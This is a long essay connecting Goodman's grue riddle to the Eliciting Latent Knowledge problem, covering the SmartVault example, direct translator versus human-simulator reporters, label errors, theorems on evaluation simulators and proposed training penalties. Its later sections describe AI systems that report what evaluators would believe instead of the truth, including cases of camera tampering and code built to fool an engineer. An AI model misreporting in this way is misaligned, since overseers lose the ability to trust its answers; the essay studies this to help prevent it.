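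### Description length

Many people first respond to the riddle by saying that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue." Description length can make this comparison exact. We write each hypothesis in a fixed code, count the bits, and prefer the shortest hypothesis that fits the data.

Suppose we encode hypotheses about emeralds in bits. One bit indicates whether the color word ever changes, and a second gives the first color word. If the word changes, another 20 bits give the date, which is enough to pick out any day in a span of about 2,870 years. "All emeralds are green" then takes 2 bits, while "All emeralds are grue" takes 22 because we have to write it as "green, changing to blue at t". But if a grue speaker builds the same code from "grue" and "bleen", the grue hypothesis takes 2 bits and the green one takes 22.

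| Hypothesis | Code with green and blue | Code with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 2 bits | 22 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 22 bits | 2 bits |

A common way to turn lengths into prior probabilities is to halve the probability for every extra bit. The first code then favors green by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, and the second favors grue by the same odds. Examining emeralds before t doesn't change these odds, or any other prior odds of green to grue.

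The standard reply is that the choice of code matters less as evidence comes in. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff showed how to assign every hypothesis that a computer program can express a prior probability based on the program's length. Marcus Hutter argued in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that this universal prior solves several old problems about induction. It gives "all emeralds are green" an initial probability above zero, which some standard priors do not, so evidence can raise it. Changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any hypothesis's program, equal to the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

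Suppose all emeralds are green, someone examines one every day, and a grue speaker using the small code always predicts the more probable color. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. The true hypothesis starts with probability 2^−22 and is never eliminated, so the grue speaker can make at most 22 mistakes. In this case the grue speaker makes only one, on the first emerald examined after t. That emerald is green, which refutes every hypothesis in the code except "grue, changing to bleen at t", so from then on the grue speaker agrees with us about emeralds.

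That is a strong guarantee about the long run, but it does not settle what color to expect at t, which is what Goodman asked. Preferring the languages people really use would keep the fixed difference in program length small, because short programs can translate between them, but this preference is close to Goodman's entrenchment.

Scott Aaronson made a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He distinguished the exact length of a hypothesis from how lengths grow as a learning problem gets bigger. Someone who has only "grue" and "bleen" must replace each "green" with a longer phrase, which might make every hypothesis ten times as long. If descriptions grow as the square of the problem's size, this change lengthens them from 10,000 bits to 100,000 at size 100. If descriptions instead doubled with each step in size, they would need more than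 10^30 bits at size 100, and a change of vocabulary alone cannot produce an increase that large.

Growth in description length matters because it determines how much data a learner needs. By a standard result, a learner whose hypothesis fits (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples can be confident that it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, where N is the number of possible hypotheses and δ is the accepted risk of failure. With ε and δ both at 1%, a learner needs about 7,400 examples to choose among the 2^100 hypotheses with 100-bit descriptions, and about 69,800 to choose among the 2^1,000 with 1,000-bit descriptions. Descriptions ten times as long therefore require roughly ten times as much data, which is inconvenient but doesn't make learning impossible.

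Aaronson did not claim this solves the riddle. He thought the remaining question, why green suits the world better than grue, is more about the world than about language. The result also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. But the only emeralds in dispute are those first examined after t, and they can't appear in a sample taken before t.

### Defining complexity and measurement together

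Scorzato thinks convexity and description length each fail alone but work together. He begins with an extreme version of the renaming problem, which Richard Feynman described in his physics lectures. If we move everything in each equation of physics to one side, square it, and add up the results to get a total Ξ, all the laws of physics fit into the formula Ξ = 0. No formula could be simpler if we measure simplicity by counting symbols, and anyone can do the same for any theory, however absurd.

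He thinks the problem is that nobody can measure Ξ directly, so he requires a theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, with the precision of each. A single direct measurement has to give a central value and a convex range around it. For example, a thermometer can show 20 °C, give or take a degree, but not "either about 20 °C or about 30 °C", although we might reach such a conclusion indirectly.

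Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation in any language. A formulation counts only if it is logically equivalent to the original and predicts the same measurements with the same precision. The second condition excludes Ξ = 0. Since the definition takes the minimum over all languages, a change of vocabulary doesn't affect a theory's complexity.

Suppose a jeweler first examines a green emerald at almost exactly time t, using a clock that could be wrong by a minute. In terms of color and time, the result is a single region, green and within a minute of t. In terms of grue and bleen, the same result splits into two regions, because the stone is grue if the jeweler examined it before t and bleen if the jeweler examined it after. Because of this split, the jeweler did not measure grue directly.

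A grue speaker could claim to have an instrument that measures grue directly. According to Scorzato, it could report a range wide enough to cover both pieces, but that would include possibilities the jeweler has excluded. It could report only one piece, but that would overstate its precision. Otherwise the grue speaker has to postulate a new physical quantity that the instrument responds to, which makes the theory longer. A more ordinary problem also arises long after t, when nobody can tell which emeralds in a box of green ones are grue without a record of when they were first examined.

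Scorzato applies the same reasoning to a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. The theory fits all the evidence. Its supporters could shorten it by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and then saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use that term throughout science without losing accuracy, they would need every survey, whatever its subject, to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

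Scorzato's rule is the most serious attempt to stop the renaming trick, because a grue speaker can't create a measuring instrument just by coining a word. It has two limits. First, we have tested spectrometers only before t, so our confidence that they will keep responding to wavelength is itself an induction. Second, Scorzato does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He regards the demand to show this as a return to Hume's problem, and he judges his rule by how well it describes the choices scientists agree on. He says he knows of no counterexample. If he is right, we know which assumption scientists make when they expect green, but we still have no reason to believe it.

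### Counting changes of mind

Oliver Schulte's rule comes from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods of forming beliefs arrive at the truth as observations accumulate. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) requires a method to eventually settle on the right answer, whatever it is. No other method that does so should be at least as fast in every case and faster in some. The method should also minimize the largest number of times it might have to retract a conjecture. The rule makes no claim about which hypothesis is simpler or more probable.

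"Grue(t)" is the version of grue in which emeralds are green before the t-th examination and blue from then on. Schulte assumes that either all the emeralds anyone ever examines are green or all of them are grue(t) for some t, with no upper limit on t. Suppose one person projects "green" as long as it fits, while another begins with grue(3). The first four emeralds they examine are green and the fifth is blue.

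| Observation | Green-projector | Grue-projector |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | all green | all grue(3) |
| Emerald 1 is green | all green | all grue(3) |
| Emerald 2 is green | all green | all grue(3) |
| Emerald 3 is green | all green | all green (retraction 1) |
| Emerald 4 is green | all green | all green |
| Emerald 5 is blue | all grue(5) (retraction 1) | all grue(5) (retraction 2) |

The green-projector retracts only if a blue emerald turns up. That happens at most once, because the emerald's position shows which hypothesis is true. If grue(3) is true, the grue-projector never retracts, while the green-projector retracts once. In other cases, the grue-projector may have to retract twice.

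The grue-projector cannot avoid the second retraction by switching from grue(3) to grue(10), then to grue(20), and so on. Each switch is another retraction, and someone who kept switching forever would never reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A reliable grue-projector must therefore settle on "all green" at some point if green emeralds keep coming, and the next emerald may then be blue, which would force another retraction. Schulte credits Kevin Kelly with first noticing this, and shows that projecting "green" is the only method that meets all three requirements.

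A grue speaker who accepts Schulte's assumptions also has to prefer green to grue. The argument depends only on which observations refute which hypotheses, and that is the same in any vocabulary. A blue emerald after a run of green ones proves one particular grue hypothesis, but no number of green emeralds proves that all emeralds are green.

The result depends on there being no last critical time. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, examines the case with a single grue hypothesis, where a cautious person can wait until t, see the emerald's color, and never retract anything. Someone who wants an answer sooner risks one retraction with either "green" or "grue", so counting retractions doesn't favor green. The same is true with a finite list of critical times. If the only critical times are 1, 2 and 3, a person who starts with grue(3) never retracts more than once,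 because a third green emerald proves that all are green.

It also matters which changes we count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes later work by Konstantin Genin and Kelly, who count only "regressive" changes, in which someone gives up a true hypothesis for a false one. In the table, the grue-projector moves from one false hypothesis to another and then to the true one, so it makes no regressive changes. Regressive changes are arguably the more important errors to avoid, but avoiding them does not exclude projecting "grue".

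David Chart's objection, published in 2000, concerns the list of hypotheses. He added predicates for emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, then green for good. Schulte calls these predicates "gruegr" in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*. One such list contains "all emeralds are grue(3)", every hypothesis on which emeralds follow grue(3) until some later point and are green from then on, and "all green", the case in which the blue period has zero length.

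Suppose the colors are green, green, blue, blue, green. Someone who projects grue(3) from the start retracts once, at the fifth emerald. Someone who projects "green" has to retract at the third emerald. If blue emeralds kept coming, that person would eventually have to settle on grue(3), and a green emerald could then force a second retraction. So on this list, Schulte's rule requires projecting "grue" after seeing only green emeralds.

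Schulte accepts that the construction is correct. He replies that his theory is for choosing a hypothesis from a given list, and that deciding which hypotheses to take seriously is a separate problem, which Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn also worked on. He had used the hypotheses in Goodman's writings without claiming they were better than others. He takes Chart's example as proof that the method has no bias toward green.

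The reply is fair, but it makes the rule much less useful for preferring green to grue. A grue speaker would naturally write down Chart's kind of list, with hypotheses such as "all grue" and "grue up to some point and bleen afterwards". It has the same form as Schulte's list with the color words exchanged. If each speaker starts from the hypotheses that are easiest to state in their own language, the rule recommends "all green" to the green speaker and "all grue" to the grue speaker.

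### Two names for the same facts

Norton offers a dilemma in reply to the worry that nothing could favor green if every rule has a grue-like twin. Either the symmetry between green and grue extends to all the relevant facts, in which case the two are only different notations, or it fails for some of them.

He illustrates the first case with an old thought experiment in which everything doubles in size overnight. Suppose that all lengths and durations double and all masses are halved. The speed of light and Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, keep the same numerical values. Gravity aside, no measurement can reveal the change. Sunlight that took 496 seconds to reach us still takes 496 seconds by our clocks, because the distance has doubled and every clock runs half as fast.

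Before that night, an emerald reflects green light with a frequency of 550 terahertz. Afterwards, by the old standard, it reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. Norton calls a thing "green#" if it is green before the change and infrared after it. The emeralds observed so far support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green#" equally well. Norton sees no harm in this, because every prism and every eye changes along with the emeralds, so the two sentences describe the same world in different units. They seem to conflict only if we combine them in a single description, much as "its length is 1" and "its length is 2.54" conflict until we learn that one is in inches and the other in centimeters. No statement in either science could express a real difference between the two worlds, though one could still insist that there is one.

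The symmetry between green and grue does not hold in our actual situation, as the wavelengths of green and grue stones show, so evidence can favor one over the other. Norton's example is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including color, but not their grue-like properties. He holds that facts like this one, which apply only within some area of science, are what justify an induction, and that no rule works everywhere.

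Norton acknowledges that we must then ask how we know this fact about gems, and that the answer will involve more inductions in gemology and chemistry. A chemist can trace the green of many emeralds to small amounts of chromium. To conclude anything about emeralds first examined after t, the chemist has to assume that the chromium in them absorbs the same light, and all the evidence for that comes from chromium examined before t.

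## The guarded diamond: what is true and what an evaluator would believe

When people train an AI system to answer questions, the rival to the truth is what the person judging the answers would believe, a far more ordinary property than being grue. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained how a system could learn to report what people would believe even if every answer rewarded in training was true. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and their main example is an imaginary vault.

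### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from theft. It has a camera, other sensors, and many devices that can work together to stop burglars. The owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system operates them in three steps:

1. A neural network called the predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs a prediction of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
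2. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, predicts how a person would rate this one.
3. The system does this for many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

The owner can follow a short, simple sequence of actions, but may not understand a long one and can then judge it only by its video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens and leaves with the real one. The video looks just as good as one in which the vault stops the thief, so it gets the same rating. Even without aiming to deceive the owner, the system can choose a sequence that lets this happen, because it chooses whatever leads to a good video.

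More cameras would help, but a system that plans well enough might get around those too, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on this, so they proposed asking the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has gone, its calculations must take account of the photograph, so the network contains information that the video does not. They called the problem of getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

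The developers add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It takes the predictor's activations and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer. They train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people can work out everything that happened. The weaker AI sometimes tampers with the camera too, but so clumsily that people notice. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the strong AI operates the vault and people can't tell what happened.

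### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues made the problem concrete by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts, with arrows showing which facts depend on which and probabilities for each dependence. Someone who knows some of the facts can use the net to calculate how probable the rest are. The predictor's net might have an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. The owner's net might have one entry for where the diamond is, with options such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

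The "direct translator" converts the first net into the second. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and answers with whichever of the owner's options covers that point. The "human simulator" takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

The table gives the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The comparison between the first and last cases comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes proposed solutions to the problem.

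| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | a diamond | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three. Developers measure a reporter's errors with a number called the loss, and they use gradient descent to repeatedly change the network's weights in whatever direction lowers it. If people label 1,000 easy cases without mistakes, both reporters match every label and have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

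There is some reason to hope for the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and translating that result may be the most natural way to answer. An earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports that many machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this. It also explains the worry, using the example of an AI that trades stocks and answers questions about companies. If the AI buys shares because it predicts a merger, we want it to tell us about the merger. But predicting how a person would answer is also a natural thing to learn, particularly for a system whose main task already involves predicting people. Researchers still describe the problem in terms of these two reporters, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does.

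The obvious remedy is to check harder cases. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She knows what she did, so she can label the case correctly even if the watchers can't. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9. A watcher who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

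Her labels rule out that simulator but not a better one. A reporter could consider all hundred weaknesses and answer as a very thorough person would. It would match every label she can supply and fail only when a trick relied on something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory. Similarly, a green emerald first examined after t refutes one version of grue but not the versions whose t is still in the future.

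### How belief resembles grue

A statement is "believed" if the evaluator would believe it after seeing the available evidence. If the evaluator is right about every checked statement, then a checked statement is believed exactly when it is true. So a statement is believed if and only if it is checked and true, or unchecked and believed. This has the same form as the definition of grue.

| Predicate | Applies to checked items if they are | Applies to unchecked items if they are |
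|---|---|---|
| Green | green | green |
| Grue | green | blue |
| True | true | true |
| Believed, if evaluators are right on all checked items | true | believed |

For the emeralds, "checked" means examined before t. Goodman's swap also works here. On the same assumption, a statement is true if and only if it is checked and believed, or unchecked and true. Someone who started from "believed" could therefore object that "true" changes its meaning between checked and unchecked statements.

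The resemblance has limits. Grue matches green on the checked emeralds by definition, but belief matches truth on the checked statements only because the evaluators happened to get every one right. "All green" and "all grue" also conflict about every unchecked emerald, while truth and belief conflict only where an evaluator would be wrong. If evaluators would be right about 95 of 100 unchecked statements, a human simulator would be wrong about only five. A few spot checks could easily miss those five, which are the ones on which the evaluators needed help.

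The most important difference is that "believed by people" is a familiar predicate with a long record of successful use. Advertisers, teachers, trial lawyers and opinion pollsters project it from people they have observed to people they haven't. Entrenchment therefore doesn't count against it as it does against "grue". Writing belief in its two-part form doesn't change this, because the predicate still applies to the same statements. If "true" and "believed" are about equally entrenched, then under Goodman's theory we should project neither, as with "grund" and "grare".

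Usefulness doesn't favor "what is true" over "what an evaluator would believe" either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's riddle with machine learning, traces our sense of similarity to what was useful to our ancestors, much as Quine did, but knowing what other people believed was often useful to them too.

Christiano and colleagues also considered a rival that resembles grue much more closely, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They set it aside in a footnote because they thought realistic regularization would deal with it. Regularization techniques discourage a network from learning needlessly complicated rules. It is hard to imagine why training would produce the banana reporter, but the human simulator follows a sensible rule that some AI systems already need for other purposes.

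Belief even has an advantage over truth as an explanation of the labels, because the evaluator's belief produces them. Grue has no such advantage, since an emerald's color doesn't depend on its being grue. If the diamond in a training case had been missing and the evaluator had been fooled, the label would still have been "safe". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

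### What a few wrong labels do

Yudkowsky (2016) described this difficulty five years earlier in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, one person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The developers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry". But each label is the last step in a chain of causes. There is a strawberry on the pedestal, she sees it, she judges it to be a strawberry, and she presses the button. A rule about a later step can fit the labels better than a rule about the strawberry, because it can also account for errors that occur between the two.

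If someone puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal during training, the evaluator presses the button. That label fits the rule "she thinks it is a strawberry" but not "it is a strawberry". Yudkowsky also imagines her slipping on a banana peel and pressing the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. Her beliefs don't explain that label, but a sufficiently capable AI could still predict it from the peel on the floor.

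An AI that tried to find out which concept the developers meant could make matters worse. It might create a plastic strawberry to see what happens. The evaluator presses the button, which supports the wrong hypothesis, because the result of the experiment depends on the same person's judgment.

Suppose developers have 1,000 labels and believe all of them are correct, but ten are wrong because the same trick with mirrors convinced the evaluators that the diamond was safe. The human simulator reproduces these errors and matches all 1,000 labels, while the truthful reporter matches only 990, so the loss favors the wrong reporter. If the ten errors had instead been random labeling mistakes that couldn't be predicted from the data, both reporters would have matched 990.

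Bayes' theorem shows how much ten labels can matter. We can treat the two reporters as hypotheses about where the labels came from, each with a 1% chance of a random slip on any label. A correct label has a probability of 0.99 under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged, just as green emeralds did for green and grue. A systematic error has a probability of 0.99 if the labels follow belief and 0.01 if they follow the truth, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of belief by 99.

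Suppose we start by favoring truth by 2^20 to 1, the same advantage green had over grue in the code built from "green" and "blue".

| Systematic errors among the 1,000 labels | Odds afterward |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,050,000 to 1 for truth |
| 1 | about 10,600 to 1 for truth |
| 2 | 107 to 1 for truth |
| 3 | about even |
| 4 | 92 to 1 for belief |
| 10 | about 86 trillion to 1 for belief |

The table shows why a preference for the truthful reporter can persist despite a few errors and then fail quickly as they accumulate. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, though, and a network may never fit ten unusual labels if developers stop training it early. Christiano and colleagues called the tolerable amount of error a "margin of error". They said that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the truthful reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000.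 At one error in a million, for instance, 10,000 labels have about a 99% chance of containing no errors.

They suggested several ways to reduce errors or make them less harmful:

- Developers can penalize an answer only if people are confident that some alternative is better.
- A second AI can point out how the evaluators might be wrong, so that they decline to judge doubtful cases.
- Developers can look for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, then remove them or examine them again. This works best if they have some questions on which the two reporters disagree.

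The first measure also addresses a problem with wording. According to a comment on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a question usually has many correct answers in ordinary language, and a system trained to imitate people has to produce the one a person would have written. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has four equally good answers. A truthful reporter that picks among them at random matches the evaluator's exact words about 250 times, while a perfect simulator of the evaluator matches them all 1,000 times. The simulator scores much higher even though the evaluators have made no mistakes. This advantage disappears if developers penalize only answers that are clearly worse.

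Yudkowsky considered label quality a central difficulty. Christiano and colleagues thought it less fundamental, because they saw promising ways to reduce errors but no reliable way to make training favor the direct translator even with perfect labels. I think their priorities are reasonable, since perfect labels would still leave the two reporters tied. But nobody has perfect labels in practice, and errors can make training favor the other reporter over the direct translator.

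### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned these arguments into theorems. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets where some nodes are an AI system's decisions and others are rewards. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the system can see that node's value when it decides.

The first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The sunshine that day, Y, influenced those measurements, so the diagram has arrows from Y to them. No instrument recorded the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the AI's answer, D. The developers see the same report and can't observe Y either. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature by checking it against the report, but their reward for an answer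 about sunshine can't depend directly on Y.

A variable is "latent" for someone who can't observe it. This can change, as when computers let people check arithmetic statements that they couldn't check with a pencil. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A variable can also be latent for both the people and the AI even though the AI is better at guessing it. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's software can work out the shapes of objects from them.

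Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

The probabilities here come from the system's model of the world, which may be wrong. The direct translator is meant to be honest about those probabilities, so it is truthful only if the predictor is right.

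A soccer referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose the referee can't see whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false, and nobody in that position could have done better. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but ignores their reports because he believes they have been bribed. His calls are also honest and sometimes false, but the errors come from his own false belief about the linesmen.

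By Theorem 4.1, if the system's observations settle the true value of Y, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so its honest and truthful answers are the same. The first referee fails a condition of the theorem because the linesmen's reports don't settle the question, and the second fails one because of a mistaken model. The observations must leave only one possible value of Y in a correct model of the world, so a source that is right 99% of the time is not enough.

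The theorem assumes that the system observes its inputs correctly and that its answer doesn't change anything in the world that affects its reward. An AI that advises a government would violate the second assumption if people acted on its advice and the outcome affected its reward. The theorem also assumes that the best way to answer changes when the environment changes, so a system can't do well everywhere without learning how the environment works. Even under these assumptions, the result holds only for "almost all" diagrams.

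Within these limits, the theorem is useful for training. Developers usually can't read a system's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but rewarding true answers has the same effect. Rewarding truth also encourages honesty in cases the theorem doesn't cover. If the first referee were rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirmed, the best policy would still be to make the call that seemed most probable, even though one in a hundred would be wrong.

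### Code that fools an engineer

All this depends on an evaluator who can recognize the truth. Friedl and colleagues examine what happens when the evaluator can't. In their example, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. They call a system that answers as the engineer would an "evaluation simulator", a more general name than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be another machine.

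Theorem 5.1 states that if an engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the most probable truth, given what the system observes, differs from the most probable verdict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug. When code has that bug, the most probable truth is "incorrect" but the most probable verdict is "correct", so answering "correct" earns the most reward. A system is robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward in every environment under consideration. If a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero and the reward depends on the real wind, such a system stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

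Random mistakes need not have this effect. Suppose a capable system assigns a 90% probability to a piece of code being incorrect, and the engineer judges code perfectly but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The probability that the engineer's label is "incorrect" is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the honest answer, "incorrect", is still the answer most likely to match the label.

Theorem 5.1 is strong because it applies to every robustly capable system, but it doesn't establish how often such a system is dishonest. Under the paper's definition, a single answer that goes against the system's own best guess makes the system dishonest. A real system also doesn't always find the answer with the highest reward, so a margin of error is possible in practice.

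Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in the training environments but would make some elsewhere, for example on code written to hide a subtle flaw. The proof compares a reward function that rewards the answer most probably true with one that rewards agreement with the engineer. In training the engineer is always right, so the same answers do best under both. A system that maximizes agreement with the engineer in every environment therefore performs perfectly in training, but on the deceptive code it answers "correct", as the engineer would. If training may produce any system that performs perfectly, it may produce this one.

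The theorem therefore shows only that training may produce the evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability. It also applies only to training that is "indifferent" between robustly capable systems. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could output any of these systems.

The argument depends mainly on that condition. By the same reasoning, a person who might adopt any hypothesis that fits a thousand green emeralds might adopt "all emeralds are grue". This is true, but it gives no reason to expect blue emeralds. Real training methods have inductive biases, so they are unlikely to treat all capable systems alike. The definition, however, depends on what developers know, so a method that in fact strongly favored honest systems would still count as indifferent until its developers had grounds to rule out the simulator.

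The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem, stating that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem leaves open that developers could train on feedback alone and still have good reason to expect honesty, if they understood their method's inductive bias well enough. They could also try to create a suitable bias, for instance with a penalty that is larger for the simulator than for the truthful reporter.

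Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers share the same variables. In the SmartVault, the predictor would have a variable for the diamond's location, just as the owner does. But a predictor might represent only atoms, or something people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues regarded this mismatch as a central part of the problem, and the theorems do not cover it. Friedl and colleagues point out that without shared variables, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

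## Rules proposed for preferring the truthful reporter

The theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved applies when training has no preference among systems that do equally well. To create a preference, developers can look beyond a reporter's answers to how it computes them. Most proposals add a penalty, so that gradient descent minimizes

loss on the labeled questions + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty matters. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator tie on loss, so the penalty decides between them. The problem is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

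In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered five penalties and described how each could fail. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a competition for better ideas. The center received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and published counterexamples to all the main families.

### The builder and the breaker

Both documents use a game-like method in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter. A "breaker" then describes a predictor, a way people might reason, and a bad reporter that the training would prefer. The builder can reply that the scenario is impossible or that training would still find the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose something else.

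In a fair test, the bad reporter's answer must be plainly false, and the predictor's own calculations must depend on the truth. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake would make a fair test, but a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years would not, because people could argue about whether the diamond is still there.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the scenario is likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. But a counterexample shows only that a rule can fail, so a rule that fails for one predictor in a million loses this game just as one that always fails does.

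### Simplicity and speed

A complexity penalty applies the idea behind description length to reporters, favoring simpler ones. The direct translator seems simpler because it only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works.

Whether the truthful reporter is simpler depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To translate the predictor's cells into these objects, a reporter needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object.

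Suppose people recognize five kinds of object, and each fits in a box of 10 by 10 cells. At one bit per cell, the patterns take 500 bits. If the rules people use to predict these objects take 5,000 bits, the direct translator is much simpler. Now suppose each object fills a box of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and its pattern can't be described in less than one bit per cell. The patterns take 5 million bits, but the people's rules may hardly have grown, because "it moves diagonally" is as short for a large object as for a small one. The penalty now favors the human simulator. As with grue, which description is shorter depends on the language. Here the language is the predictor's internal one, which the developers didn't choose.

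A penalty on computation time is proposed for a similar reason. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the whole video, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10^13 nodes, a translator that has to look at many of them will be slow, and the simulator will be faster if the human reasoning is easy to carry out.

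Some reasoning, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, is far too hard for either reporter, so it would give neither an advantage. Developers would need training cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy to answer by looking up the predictor's results. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might build such a dataset, and they found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones.

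### The robber who tampers first

The finished video is the predictor's most "downstream" result, meaning the one it computes last. A human simulator has to read the video, but a direct translator can read earlier results, such as the diamond's location. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything else itself.

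Suppose a robber hangs a fake picture of the room in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long afterward, the picture rips, and someone who watches to the end will conclude that the diamond is gone. The direct translator can give that answer once the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator can't give it until the predictor has computed the rip, so the penalty favors the direct translator, as intended.

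Now suppose a more careful robber first alters the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it.

| Robber | Latest event the predictor has computed | Where the diamond ends up | What a viewer will believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs a picture that later rips | The picture goes up | not yet known | not yet known |
| Hangs a picture that later rips | The robber takes the diamond | gone | not yet known |
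| Hangs a picture that later rips | The picture rips | gone | gone |
| Alters the camera first | The robber alters the camera | not yet known | safe |
| Alters the camera first | The robber takes the diamond | gone | safe |

The penalty favors answering as early as possible. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that a viewer will believe so. This shortcut gives correct answers in training, where viewers are right. With the careful robber, the reporter stops at the altered camera and answers that the diamond is still there, before the predictor has worked out whether a theft takes place.

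Several entrants in the competition proposed related penalties, such as one on the number of activations a reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center replied, almost as before, that a reporter may need to read only a few activations to work out what people will believe, but more to work out the truth. Requiring the reporter to read a fixed set of activations doesn't help if the predictor has no fixed place for each fact. The predictor might, for example, keep a list of sentences in whatever order it derived them.

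The reporter with the shortcut is still better than the plain human simulator, because it may have to work out the truth in other cases. Christiano and colleagues hoped better penalties would typically force a bad reporter to contain something like the direct translator, which developers might then separate from the shortcuts. They considered this plausible but less than 50% likely.

### A reporter that fits one predictor

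A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different internal code. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors. This suggests penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

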